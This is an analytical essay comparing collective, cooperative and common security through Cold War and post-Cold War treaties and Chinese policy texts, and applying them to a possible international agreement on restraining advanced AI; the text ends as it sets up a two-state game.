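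In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council in protest at the exclusion of China's new communist government, so he was not there to veto a response. The Council called the attack a breach of the peace and recommended that members help the South. Sixteen of about sixty members sent combat forces, the United States by far the most. Kissinger thinks the boycott alone made this action possible. The Soviet delegate returned in August. Late that year China entered the war on the northern side, and the armistice of 1953 left the dividing line close to where it had been. The intervention saved South Korea, but it took three years of war and did not defeat China, the major power that had joined the North.

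Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Security Council ordered a trade embargo within a week. In November it authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not leave by 15 January. An American-led coalition attacked two days after the deadline and drove Iraq out by the end of February. The conditions were close to ideal, with a single aggressor much weaker than the coalition and no permanent member willing to protect it with a veto. Mearsheimer still thought the episode would worry small states, because the United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition and Kuwait was under occupation all that time.

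The Security Council did not order any country to fight in either war. It recommended military assistance in Korea and authorised force against Iraq, so countries that did not fight broke no obligation. Both operations resembled defensive coalitions with a United Nations mandate, and they are weak evidence that states would honour an obligation to fight accepted years in advance. The embargo on Iraq is better evidence because it was binding, but it required members only to give up trade, not to risk lives.

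Kissinger writes that collective security has never defeated aggression involving a major power. A small country that broke an agreement on AI restraint might face a collective response, as Iraq did after invading Kuwait. The United States or China would be much harder to punish than Italy was in 1935, since either could veto UN sanctions and few states could afford to stop trading with it.

### Mearsheimer and the Kupchans

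The Kuwait war helped revive interest in collective security in the 1990s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Trouble with Collective Security* (1995) also names the end of the division of the world between two superpowers and the Clinton administration's liking for multilateral action as reasons. Mearsheimer's article was partly a response to this revival. He is a realist, which in international relations means someone who thinks states must look after themselves because nobody else will protect them.

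Mearsheimer argued that collective security requires states to accept three rules that go against how they usually behave. They must give up force as a way of changing the existing order, treat an attack on any state as an attack on themselves, and trust each other to do both. Trust is the most important, because a state that relies on the system may lose everything if others do not come to its aid. He thought the theory could not explain where this trust would come from. Its supporters assume that some states will turn aggressive, since otherwise the system would have no purpose. But if any state might become an aggressor, every state still has reason to fear the others.

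He added that parliaments will want to debate each war instead of committing in advance, and that governments usually try to contain a local conflict, whereas collective security would make it international. The system also depends on people who hate war enough to renounce it but will readily go to war for strangers. By 1992 even Claude, its best-known theorist, had given up on it. Mearsheimer quotes his judgement that putting the theory into practice was "not a possibility to be taken seriously".

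The Kupchans replied in *The Promise of Collective Security* (1995) that Mearsheimer had attacked only the ideal form, in which every member has a binding duty to respond to any aggression anywhere. They argued that collective security could also take weaker forms, such as a *concert*, in which a few great powers consult regularly and decide case by case what to do. Their model was the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic wars. Mearsheimer had already denied that a concert is a form of collective security. His usage is clearer here, because great powers that may decide to do nothing have not promised a victim anything.

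The Kupchans' other argument is harder to dismiss. They held that collective security should be compared with what states do without it, which is to look for allies once they feel threatened. Those efforts also come late, and states try to leave the burden to others there too. An organisation that makes its members consult, and commits them at least in principle to opposing aggression, should produce a larger coalition sooner. If some members don't help, the threatened states can still band together as they would have without it. The Kupchans also argued that the system does not need complete trust at the start, because regular cooperation can build it.

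The 1930s do not settle this part of the dispute, because ordinary alliances failed as well as the League of Nations. France had an alliance treaty with Czechoslovakia, but in 1938 it helped hand part of Czechoslovakia's territory to Germany.

Much depends on what members do with their own defences. If they keep their forces and allies, as the Kupchans assumed, a broken promise leaves them little worse off. But they also continue to frighten their neighbours, and their promise to enforce the peace gives them a reason to keep forces that arms limits would remove. If they disarm because they trust the promise, Mearsheimer's warning applies in full. A concert avoids some of this risk because it requires less of its members, but it depends on agreement among the great powers, so it has no way to respond when one of them is the aggressor.

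## Cooperative security: reassurance and transparency in the 1990s

Under collective security, states promise to respond once an attack begins or looks likely. The Americans who developed cooperative security wanted governments to act earlier, in peacetime, by agreeing to limit their forces so that no state could launch a large-scale invasion. If the limits held, a coalition would seldom have to form, and less would depend on whether its members kept their promises.

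### A programme for the major military powers

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American forces lost the enemy they had spent forty years preparing to fight. In a 1992 essay, Carter and colleagues called for "comprehensive security cooperation among the major military establishments". Several recent treaties already contained some of the measures they wanted, but apart from the limits on long-range nuclear weapons, those measures applied only to Europe.

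Janne Nolan, a senior fellow at Brookings, edited *Global Engagement* (1994), which developed the idea of cooperative security. The consortium behind it had thirty-four members, including Condoleezza Rice, a future secretary of state. According to Carnegie Quarterly, by the time the book was out, Carter had joined Perry in the Clinton administration and was running its denuclearisation work in the former Soviet Union. Two of the idea's originators could therefore try part of it.

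The consortium's central rule was that a state may use its own forces only to defend its own territory, and may send them to fight abroad only with international consent. To make the rule credible, governments would regulate the size, equipment, investment and operations of all their forces. For example, an army could keep enough anti-tank weapons to stop an invader, but not the mass of tanks and supply units it would need to invade another country. These limits would not necessarily apply to a future international force.

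States would keep to the limits through what the consortium called "institutionalized consent". A government can stop consenting as soon as it becomes suspicious of the others, so permanent institutions were supposed to give each government regular evidence that the others were complying, and somewhere to raise its doubts.

The rule would have required the most from the United States, which kept much of its military for wars overseas. Nolan thought the country was far from ready for it. She saw a foreign policy debate between people who yearned for military superiority and people who wanted to withdraw from the world, and she thought neither side accepted that other countries might deserve equality.

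### The working parts

Some people, including the Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, used the term "cooperative security" more loosely, but the American programme specified that governments would exchange reports on their own forces and independent monitors would check them. A report is useful even if the government may be lying. If inspectors find 350 tanks at a base, the count alone proves nothing, but if the government had declared 300, it has to explain the other 50.

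All the significant military powers would have to belong and be bound by the same rules. But equal rules don't make states equally safe. If every country cut its forces by a fifth, the strongest would still be the strongest. Leonard Spector and Jonathan Dean, who wrote the volume's chapter on practical tools, recognized that a state would need reassurance about neighbours of similar strength, much stronger powers, and weaker ones that might suddenly catch up.

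They therefore proposed several overlapping arrangements. Regional agreements like Europe's would reassure neighbours, while treaties against the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons would make it harder for a weaker state to gain a sudden advantage. States would have only a "rule of restraint" to protect them from a distant great power. It limited force to self-defence or joint action to enforce the system's norms. This protection looks the weakest, because the great power would keep the means of attack and promise not to use them.

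The consortium reserved sanctions, and ultimately military enforcement, for a state that kept breaking the rules after persuasion failed. At that point, the scheme comes close to collective security. James Shear, who wrote the chapter on global institutions, considered the full version "far too radical by contemporary standards to be achieved quickly".

### Why openness should produce compliance

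Antonia and Abram Chayes gave the fullest account of why states would comply with treaties without much threat of punishment. In their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*, they studied treaties on subjects from arms control to trade and found that coercive enforcement was rare, because sanctions are costly and hard to organise. They proposed a "managerial" model instead, in which the parties keep discussing how the rules apply, and the discussion puts pressure on a party that is not fully complying.

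On their account, transparency lets a government see that others are complying, so it need not fear that they are taking advantage of it. A government thinking of cheating has to expect that others will notice. One that appears to be cheating has to justify itself, which also gives an innocent government the chance to clear up a misunderstanding.

Jervis's Stag Hunt shows how inspection can reassure states. Suppose a state gives the outcomes a value of 4 if everyone disarms, 3 if it alone stays armed, 2 if everyone arms and 0 if it alone disarms. If it thinks the others will disarm with probability q, disarming has an expected value of 4q and staying armed has an expected value of 3q + 2(1 − q). It should disarm only if q is more than two-thirds. Inspection can raise q by providing evidence about the others. It can also make disarming alone less bad by giving early warning of a breach. If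 this raises the value of disarming alone from 0 to 1, the state should disarm whenever q is more than one-half.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the top two values change places, so the state gets 4 by staying armed alone and 3 if everyone disarms. It now does better by staying armed whatever it believes about the others, so evidence that they are complying makes no difference. Transparency helps only if the others act on what they see. If they will rearm when they discover a breach, a state that cheats gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, so it does better on average by complying as long as the chance of detection is above one-half. The Chayeses' account is therefore strongest for states that want mutual restraint but doubt one another. Restraining a state that wants to be the only one armed also requires a threat, even if the threat is only to abandon the agreement.

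Antonia Chayes was more cautious a decade later in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (2006). She had read the classified minutes of the committee where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance with their nuclear treaties. She found little cooperation and "much finger pointing" in the minutes from the Reagan years. The two countries seldom broke the treaties, but she thought the weapons themselves had deterred them far more than verification had.

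She also saw that inspection was getting harder. Satellites could count missile silos, but biological weapons are small and their ingredients have civilian uses, so inspectors need much more access and can offer much less reassurance. She repeated the defence analyst Fred Iklé's famous question, "After Detection ... What?", and doubted that sanctions would stop a leadership determined to get nuclear weapons. Even so, she favoured intrusive inspection wherever it would make a country safer. Her best evidence was Iraq, where United Nations inspectors had judged the state of the weapons programmes more accurately than American intelligence did before the 2003 invasion.

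### From denying technology to disclosing its use

The consortium also wanted to change how governments handled dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Western countries had long refused to sell much of it to states they distrusted, but the consortium thought this policy was failing. Governments applied their export controls badly and inconsistently, and excluded countries resented the discrimination and looked for ways around the controls. More and more of those countries could also train their own scientists, and would soon be able to develop the deadliest weapons without foreign suppliers.

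The alternative was disclosure. Suppose a firm sells a large fermenter, which can produce vaccines or grow anthrax. The seller would report the sale, the buyer would declare the machine's purpose, and monitors could later visit the plant to check. Enforcement would follow only if this cooperation broke down.

Carnegie Quarterly acknowledges that the change was risky. A country could declare a peaceful use for years while its engineers gained experience, then expel the monitors and convert the plant. Disclosure gives warning of this but does not prevent it, so its value depends on whether other states can respond before the conversion is complete. The case against denial is also weaker where a few suppliers control the technology, as with advanced AI chips. The United States restricts these chips through export controls, while some proposals would rely on disclosure.

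The United States itself was reluctant to accept intrusive inspection. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached twenty-eight conditions. One allowed the country to refuse a short-notice "challenge" inspection on national security grounds, and another barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The United States later rejected a protocol on verifying the ban on biological weapons. Chayes says that it resisted intrusive inspection partly to protect trade secrets and national security, and that its exceptions invited other governments to claim the same.

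### The European treaties

The consortium took Europe as its model, and two agreements there came closest to what it had in mind. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990 to reduce the danger of a surprise attack. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments*. The equal ceilings removed the Warsaw Pact's large lead in numbers. The parties also exchanged data on their weapons and let one another inspect them.

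The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over one another's territory with standard cameras and sensors, and share the results. Countries without spy satellites could therefore look for troop concentrations themselves instead of relying on what Washington or Moscow told them.

Neither treaty is now in force between Russia and the West. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020. In an essay in Krepon's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the law professor David Koplow called the decision misguided and a severe blow to stability. In June 2021, Vladimir Putin signed a bill to withdraw Russia as well (Isachenkov, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*, 2021).

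The CFE treaty took longer to fail. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), Russia suspended its participation in 2007, announced in 2015 that it would stop attending the treaty's consultative group, and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO responded that its members intended to suspend the treaty because they could not go on observing it while Russia did not. Ukraine waited until September 2026 to suspend a related 1996 document that had limited it to 400 tanks in the Odesa region.

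Other members knew from 2007 that Russia was no longer taking part, but knowing this did not bring it back. In one sense the outcome fits the Chayeses' theory, since they had said that states would comply for as long as they found the limits consistent with their own security. But their managerial model depends on continuing discussion, so it provides little help when a major power stops attending the meetings.

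### Nunn–Lugar

The most tangible result of cooperation was the disposal of Soviet weapons. In November 1991, Congress authorised $400 million to help the disintegrating Soviet Union secure and destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons. The programme, which Perry later called "defense by other means", took its name from its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Opponents saw it as foreign aid that would free Soviet money for new weapons (Woolf, 2008, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*), but the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8.

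Steinbruner's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science credits the Carnegie Corporation's project on cooperative security with helping to start the programme. He writes that between 1991 and 2007 the United States provided about $1.8 billion, and that the two countries jointly deactivated about 2,500 delivery systems (the missiles, aircraft and other equipment that carry nuclear weapons).

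Steinbruner's figure is too low for the programme as a whole. According to Woolf, Congress authorised about $6.5 billion for the Pentagon's part alone through the 2007 budget year, and appropriated nearly $10 billion including the Energy and State Departments. Steinbruner may have had a narrower category in mind. Woolf puts the funding for eliminating long-range nuclear delivery systems in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus at about $2.1 billion, including some money for 2008.

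Steinbruner's number of delivery systems is plausible, but it depends on what counts as one. Woolf lists 611 land-based missiles, 563 submarine-launched missiles and 152 heavy bombers, which makes 1,326. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs the Pentagon's programme, also counts air-launched missiles. Its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) includes 906 of them in a total of 2,527 missiles. A later DTRA summary lists 2,531 missiles and more than 1,300 silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Steinbruner must therefore have counted air-launched missiles, launchers or both.

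The two governments achieved all this with less openness than the theory called for. Russia did not let Americans inside its warhead storage sites until the two sides reached new agreements in 2003. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for such sites, and the Russian defence ministry said it would install the fencing itself but reportedly made little progress. The United States also helped build a store at Mayak for material from dismantled warheads. It opened in 2006 without an agreement on how Americans could confirm where the material came from. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel in its space rockets.

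Steinbruner blamed the programme's limits on the nuclear forces that both countries kept. The American arsenal had shrunk, but enough of it remained on immediate alert to devastate Russia and threaten the weapons Russia would need to retaliate. The United States was also losing interest in treaties and putting more emphasis on the ability to strike first. Russian commanders could accept American money to destroy old missiles, but they still had to plan for an American attack on the remaining ones. Cooperation was therefore mostly confined to weapons that Russia no longer needed.

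The agreement that governed the Pentagon's work in Russia expired in June 2013, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reported that many of the projects were winding down. The last biological projects ended after Russia seized Crimea, and DTRA's *Biological Threat Reduction Engagement with the Russian Federation* (2022) records no new funding for Russia after the 2014 budget year. The programme now works in other countries, where much of its work is on dangerous pathogens, and it has helped to destroy chemical weapons from Libya and Syria.

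### Compatible aims and live rivalries

Supporters of cooperative security, like those of common security, accept an opponent's right to defend its territory and want to limit the means of attack. But the consortium assumed its members had "fundamentally compatible security objectives" and mainly needed to convince one another that their intentions were peaceful. The Palme Commission assumed active rivals who might agree on little beyond survival. Common security requires only two rivals to take part, while cooperative security requires every significant military power.

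The history of the term blurs this distinction. Steinbruner traces it to the Gorbachev years, when it meant that each side would recognise the other's right to territorial defence and both would restrain offensive operations. Palme could have accepted that definition almost unchanged. The CFE treaty dates from the same period, and its equal ceilings provided the rough parity in conventional forces that his commission had asked for in 1982. The term came to mean what Steinbruner calls "a fundamental transformation of security relationships" only after the Soviet collapse.

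The same treaty can therefore serve either idea, but the two differ when relations deteriorate. A supporter of common security would say that hostility makes limits more necessary, whereas hostility removes something that cooperative security depends on. In 2023 the American government's reasoning was closer to cooperative security. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued that Russia's withdrawal and its war on Ukraine had altered circumstances essential to the members' consent. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023) announced that the United States would suspend its CFE obligations towards every other party, not only Russia.

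### The realist criticism

Barry Posen and Andrew Ross assessed cooperative security as one of four possible American strategies in *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy* (1996–97). They regarded it as an attempt to repair collective security but thought it kept the main defects, such as states' reluctance to fight for distant victims. They also argued that defeating one aggressor would not necessarily deter the next, who might think the circumstances different, and that the strategy relied too heavily on arms control.

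Steinbruner observes that realists rely on superior military power, which seems to require advantages that only the United States had recently enjoyed. This is a fair objection to realism as advice for all states, since most cannot be superior, but it does not show that cooperation would protect them better.

He also sets out a "globalist" answer. It holds that no country any longer had the incentive or the capacity for massive aggression, and that the main threat came from civil violence and terrorism, which endangered an economy all countries shared. Cooperation would then become the first priority of security policy, even for the United States. Steinbruner left open which of the two views was right. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is strong evidence against the globalist one.

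A stronger answer is that Posen and Ross's objections mostly concern enforcement, whereas the consortium wanted to reduce the means of attack beforehand. An aggressor that first has to rebuild its forces gives others time to prepare. Even if cooperation later collapses, some of its results can last. The end of the Nunn–Lugar programme in Russia did not bring back the missiles it had destroyed, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan still have no nuclear weapons. This argument works best for weapons that are slow and expensive to replace.

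Ukraine's experience also supports the realists. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, over which it had never had operational control, and Russia later invaded. The consortium wanted to keep NATO as insurance against a resurgent Germany or Russia, so that states would not depend on cooperation alone. But NATO's expansion put strain on the cooperative system, and Russia gave the expansion as a reason for leaving the CFE treaty.

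## What the labels in a document show

In December 1997, NATO's foreign ministers described that expansion as part of a process leading to a Euro-Atlantic area "characterized by cooperative security". Earlier that year, Russia and NATO had signed a Founding Act that promised a lasting peace on the same principle. Michael Mihalka quotes both texts in Cohen and Mihalka's *Cooperative Security: New Horizons for International Order* (2001), a pair of essays from the Marshall Center, a German-American defence institute. Russia and NATO could agree on the phrase because it left open whether NATO should admit Russia's neighbours, the question that divided them.

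Writers have used "common," "collective" and "cooperative security" for arrangements with very different obligations, so the term a proposal uses shows less about what it would require than it seems to.

### The same words for different schemes

In a passage that Mihalka quotes, Carter and colleagues wrote that their version of cooperative security did not deal directly with violence inside states. Two years later, Gareth Evans (1994), then Australia's foreign minister, focused mainly on that violence in his speech *Cooperating for Peace*. He noted that 79 of the 82 armed conflicts between 1989 and 1992 had taken place within states. He wanted regional centres for preventive diplomacy, and after the genocide in Rwanda he was willing to reconsider a standing United Nations force, which he had earlier dismissed as unrealistic.

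He called all this cooperative security too. He used the term to cover collective security, common security and *comprehensive security*, the view that a country's safety depends on its economy, society and environment as well as its armed forces. He valued the term partly because it encouraged an attitude of reassurance and openness more than one of deterrence and secrecy. But he conceded that labels "only go part of the way".

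The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is an unofficial network of research institutes. Its mid-1990s memorandum, *The Concepts of Comprehensive Security and Cooperative Security*, treats comprehensive security as the overarching idea, with elements of both cooperative and common security. CSCAP chose the term partly because the ASEAN Regional Forum, where the region's governments discuss security, had already recognised it.

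CSCAP openly wanted a concept that very different governments could accept. It had to be adaptable and not too ambitious, and each state would be free to stress the parts that suited it. The resulting list of possible threats includes invasion, epidemics, lost export earnings and a severe decline in ethical standards. CSCAP tried to set a limit by counting a problem only if someone perceives it as threatening vital interests or core values, but it admitted that this was subjective. Under this test, China could call American controls on chip exports a threat to its security, and the United States could say the same of China's progress in AI. A government that endorses the concept therefore tells its neighbours very little about what it will do.

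Richard Cohen, a former British army officer, thought cooperative security had become a catchphrase and tried to make it practical. His essay in the 2001 volume describes four concentric rings. The innermost is individual security, meaning human rights. Around it are collective security among the members, collective defence against outsiders, and the promotion of stability in nearby regions, by force if necessary. He believed only liberal democracies could reliably sustain such a system, and he judged NATO to be the only organisation that worked in all four rings.

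Mihalka's essay in the same volume defines cooperative security as anything states do to make war less likely or less destructive without directing it at a particular state. Members need not share values, but their leaders must believe they have a future in common. His main example was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members had not fought a war with one another since 1964 although, in his view, none of them was a mature liberal democracy. He thought shared values made deeper cooperation possible. When militias devastated East Timor in 1999, ASEAN could not agree on a policy, partly because Indonesia, a founding member, considered the territory an internal matter.

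An AI agreement between the United States and China could be cooperative security in Mihalka's sense but not in Cohen's, because Cohen limits the term to liberal democracies and China is not one. Mihalka considered the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow the best example of cooperative security between two states, although the Palme Commission had developed the concept of common security for that same relationship.

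Mihalka did not keep to his own definition either. He called NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo a "cooperative security enforcement action", although NATO had bombed a particular state, Yugoslavia. A proposal's opening definition is therefore worth checking against its later examples.

### Whether alliances belong

Users of these terms differ most over alliances. Cohen made collective defence one of his rings. The Canadian political scientist David Dewitt, writing about the Pacific in *Common, Comprehensive, and Cooperative Security* (1994), distinguished the three ideas. He saw cooperative security as a gradual process that could work alongside existing alliances while governments got used to talking to one another. NATO's 2010 Strategic Concept made cooperative security one of the alliance's three core tasks, with collective defence and crisis management, and the 2022 version kept it. In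 2010, the task covered partnerships with other countries, arms control and the admission of new members.

CSCAP's members thought that regional cooperation should not be directed against any country, and they called alliances "a diminished option" for managing the region's security.

Governments in Asia have never agreed on whether cooperative security should add to alliances or replace them. In *Searching for Cooperative Security 2.0* (2015), Paul Evans, a Canadian scholar unconnected to the Australian minister's project, recalls that the Japanese diplomat Yukio Satoh and others who planned the ASEAN Regional Forum expected it to build confidence within a system that still included America's alliances. Evans found that Washington and Beijing both wanted stronger regional institutions, but the Americans saw these as an addition to their alliances and the Chinese saw them as possible successors,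 at least in the long run. If both governments praised cooperative security in a joint statement on AI, they could still expect different futures for the American alliances with Japan and South Korea.

### Collective security in the Palme report

The Palme Commission's report, the founding text of common security, also contains a proposal for collective security. *Common Security* (2007), an entry in David Capie and Paul Evans's *Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon*, notes that the commission wanted to strengthen the United Nations' collective security functions. The commission proposed a scheme for border conflicts in the Third World, which Palme described to the General Assembly as "a first step towards collective security".

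The scheme had three stages. If one party to a dispute warned of a possible conflict, the Secretary-General would send a fact-finding mission. With the consent of at least one party, he could then ask the Security Council to authorise a team of military observers. Finally, at one party's request, the Council could send a UN force to that party's territory, where it would visibly deter an attack. The permanent members would agree in advance to support these steps or, as far as possible, not to vote against them.

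If an attack came too suddenly for any of this, the Council would send troops to establish a ceasefire and tell the aggressor to withdraw. If the aggressor refused, the Council would consider mandatory economic sanctions. The commission wanted the UN to be able to reverse aggression by force one day, but did not think this possible in the near future.

This is a limited form of collective security. It names no enemy beforehand and provides for action against an aggressor. But it covers only some conflicts, and the main promise comes from five governments rather than all members. It also relies on deterrence, which the commission wanted to replace between the superpowers. The two proposals were compatible because they dealt with different dangers. Palme expected the scheme to help the superpowers too, since each would feel less need to intervene in a distant war if it could expect the other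 to stay out.

When a proposal exists in several languages, its label may be a translator's choice. The Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983), the French version of the report that the United Nations circulated, uses "sécurité collective" for common security in its title and in the heading above the six principles. It later uses the same phrase for the border scheme, which it describes as a modified version of the collective security in the UN Charter. A French reader could tell the two ideas apart only by their obligations. Common security requires rivals to restrain their own arms, while the border scheme has the Security Council send troops to protect a threatened state.

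### China's four adjectives

Chinese officials often call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. The formula developed from the *new security concept*, which China put forward in the late 1990s. According to that concept, states could make themselves safer through diplomacy and trade, and antagonistic blocs were a relic of the Cold War.

Xi Jinping presented the four adjectives together in a speech at a conference in Shanghai in May 2014. He said security should protect every country (common), cover both military and other threats (comprehensive), be pursued by states through dialogue (cooperative), and go together with economic development (sustainable). He also criticised military alliances aimed at third parties.

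Palme might have agreed with much of this, but Xi's definition of "common" leaves out the mutual vulnerability of two rivals. It is closer to the looser usage in *Promoting Security*. His definition of "cooperative" requires dialogue but does not mention inspection. Paul Evans observes that the phrases were already "commonly used if not widely understood" across the region. He adds that many people were suspicious of them, partly because Chinese leaders were criticising America's alliances at the same time.

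The formula of common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security became the first commitment of China's Global Security Initiative in 2022. A year later it appeared in the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates to 20 October 2023. The introduction to the AI initiative urges all countries to commit to this vision of security and to give equal weight to development and security. A government could endorse that vision without disclosing a data centre, admitting an inspector or delaying a training run.

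### What China's AI documents ask of states

Official texts since then have mostly used other words. The English version of China's 2025 action plan, published as Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses none of the four adjectives in the six principles it calls on all parties to act on. The principles are serving people for good, respect for sovereignty, an orientation towards development, security and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

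In July 2026 China held a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that the diplomat Liu Bin gave four principles there: openness and win-win cooperation, security and controllability, mutual learning among civilisations, and solidarity. Liu invited all countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before, and described it as a platform for building trust and consensus. Either a discussion forum or an inspectorate could have those aims, so a reader would need to know what members must report, and to whom, to tell which one it is.

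"Cooperation" in these texts often means spreading AI rather than limiting it. In the national plan summarised in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China promises more high-quality data, better access to computing power and support for open-source development. Poorer countries may well want all three, but these measures do not restrain anyone, and wider access to computing power could make a compute threshold harder to enforce.

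The most specific of the recent texts omits the formula. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) declares that no country "shall" sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. This prohibition is clear enough that one could say what would count as breaking it. Nearly everything else is something countries "should" do, such as avoid a cyber arms race and promote global standards for testing and assessing the risks of large AI models.

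Some of these demands resemble the older ideas. The objections to an arms race and to pursuing hegemony through technology are close to Palme's thinking. Shared testing could become part of a cooperative security arrangement if governments agreed on who would run the tests and gave the testers access to the models. The paper does not settle either point, and as a position paper it binds nobody, including the government that issued it.

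The paper also asserts that every country has the right to choose its own path of AI development. China could still accept a limit by treaty, since a state exercises its sovereignty when it consents to one. But the principle would give China or any other country grounds to reject a limit that others tried to impose. The assertion matters more for an agreement on AI restraint than the four adjectives do, because it affects how the parties could treat a country that refuses to join.

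None of this shows that China is unwilling to accept duties, and its government has already imposed some at home. A speech on China's position published by Fudan University mentions China's interim measures regulating generative AI services, alongside a general appeal to "all countries" to guard against misuse. The international documents show what China wants other governments to endorse, but not what it would accept in a negotiation with the United States.

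### When a label counts as evidence

A label is useful evidence when its authors define it and the definition rules something out. Carter and colleagues' definition ruled out forces built for invasion, and Cohen's ruled out members that were not liberal democracies. The reader should judge such a proposal by its own definition, even if other people use the term differently. Xi also defined his terms, but his definitions seem to exclude no peaceful policy other than an alliance aimed at somebody.

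A label can also help to interpret an unclear duty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the context for interpreting a treaty includes its preamble. Suppose an article in an AI agreement between the United States and China required them to "respond jointly to serious violations". A preamble that invoked common security would favour reading the article as a duty to consult and remove the cause of the violation. If the preamble instead invoked collective security and cited Chapter VII of the UN Charter, joint sanctions would be a more natural reading. Neither preamble could create a duty to respond if the articles contained none.

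Otherwise, only a document's obligations show which idea of security it relies on. A reader can test a label by removing it and checking whether any government would have to act differently. Removing the four adjectives from the 2023 initiative would not change what states have to do. The Palme Commission's border scheme would still have the Security Council send troops to a threatened state if the words "collective security" were removed, so a reader could identify the idea from the procedure alone.

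A label that fails this check may still show where a text came from or whom its authors hope to persuade. If American experts put China's formula into a draft treaty, they would probably be trying to make the draft acceptable to Beijing. A negotiator would want to know that, but would still have to read the draft's articles to see whether it provided for inspections.

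## How to identify the idea behind a proposal

To identify the idea behind a draft treaty, a reader has to know what its inspections are for and what happens if inspectors find a breach. An inspection clause alone is not enough, because the Palme Commission wanted inspections between rivals that it expected to remain rivals, while the Americans who developed cooperative security wanted them among states whose aims they thought compatible.

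### Five questions

A reader can put the same five questions to any proposal, in this order:

1. Who or what is the danger?
2. Who must belong?
3. What does each party give up?
4. Why would a party comply?
5. What happens after a breach?

The table gives the answers each idea implies. It also has columns for deterrence, collective defence and defensive coalitions, because a proposal may match one of those rather than any of the three ideas.

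| | Common security | Collective security | Cooperative security | Deterrence | Collective defence | Defensive coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | A known rival, and the fear each side causes the other | Any member that turns aggressor | The means of large-scale attack, whoever has them | An opponent that may act | An outsider that may attack | A threat that already exists |
| **Members** | The rivals | Enough states to outmatch any one of them, ideally all | Every significant military power | None needed; one state can threaten alone | The allies | Whoever can help defeat the threat |
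| **What each gives up** | The capabilities that most frighten the rival | Aggression, and the freedom to stay neutral | Forces fit for invasion, and secrecy about the rest | Nothing | The freedom to ignore an attack on an ally | Troops and money until the threat is gone |
| **Reason to comply** | A frightened rival is dangerous | The others would act together against a violator | Each can see that the others comply | The threatened loss outweighs the gain | Each may need the same help | All want the threat defeated |
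| **After a breach** | The rivals talk and look for the cause | All members act against the violator | The violator has to explain itself; sanctions come last | The threatening state carries out its threat | The allies help the victim | No agreed response; a partner may simply leave |

Advocates of AI restraint often describe the danger as the technology itself. Cooperative security is the closest match, since it focuses on the means of attack rather than a particular enemy. But it was still a response to what governments might do with those means, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could cause a catastrophe without any state attacking another. A plan concerned only with that danger has no exact match in the first row of the table, so the reader has to identify the idea behind it from the other four rows.

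A proposal may be open to every country and still depend on only a few. Readers can check this by asking which countries' absence would make it fail. If an AI treaty could work without Brazil but not without China, its openness to all countries is not evidence that it relies on collective security.

The concessions a party makes can include information. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off: monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the monitored state. Katzke and Futerman expect the trade-off to be mild for a ban on superintelligence. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, so inspectors could tell it apart from most civilian AI, and a government could keep it away from the chips that run its military's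 AI. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Their argument is also less convincing where a company trains its commercial models and its most advanced ones in the same buildings.

The reason for complying deserves the most weight, because two treaties can have the same members and the same limit on training compute but rest on different ideas. A reader can look for that reason by asking what would make a party leave. Under common security, a party would leave if it came to believe its rival could no longer harm it. Under collective security, it would leave if it stopped expecting the others to punish it. Under cooperative security, it would leave if it could no longer see what the others were doing.

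Sanctions appear in more than one kind of scheme, so it matters who has to impose them. Under collective security, states must act even when the breach hasn't harmed them, whereas in deterrence the threatened state acts for itself.

Some proposals fail the test for all three ideas. Katzke and Futerman describe one they oppose, in which a coalition of democracies would build superintelligence first and use its lead to protect itself from authoritarian states. The threat comes from known outsiders, the members are allies, and no member gives up building anything. This is closest to collective defence, even if its supporters were to call it collective security.

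### The same game under each idea

A small game shows what each idea is meant to change. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence, with the same illustrative payoffs as the earlier Stag Hunt example. Each state gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

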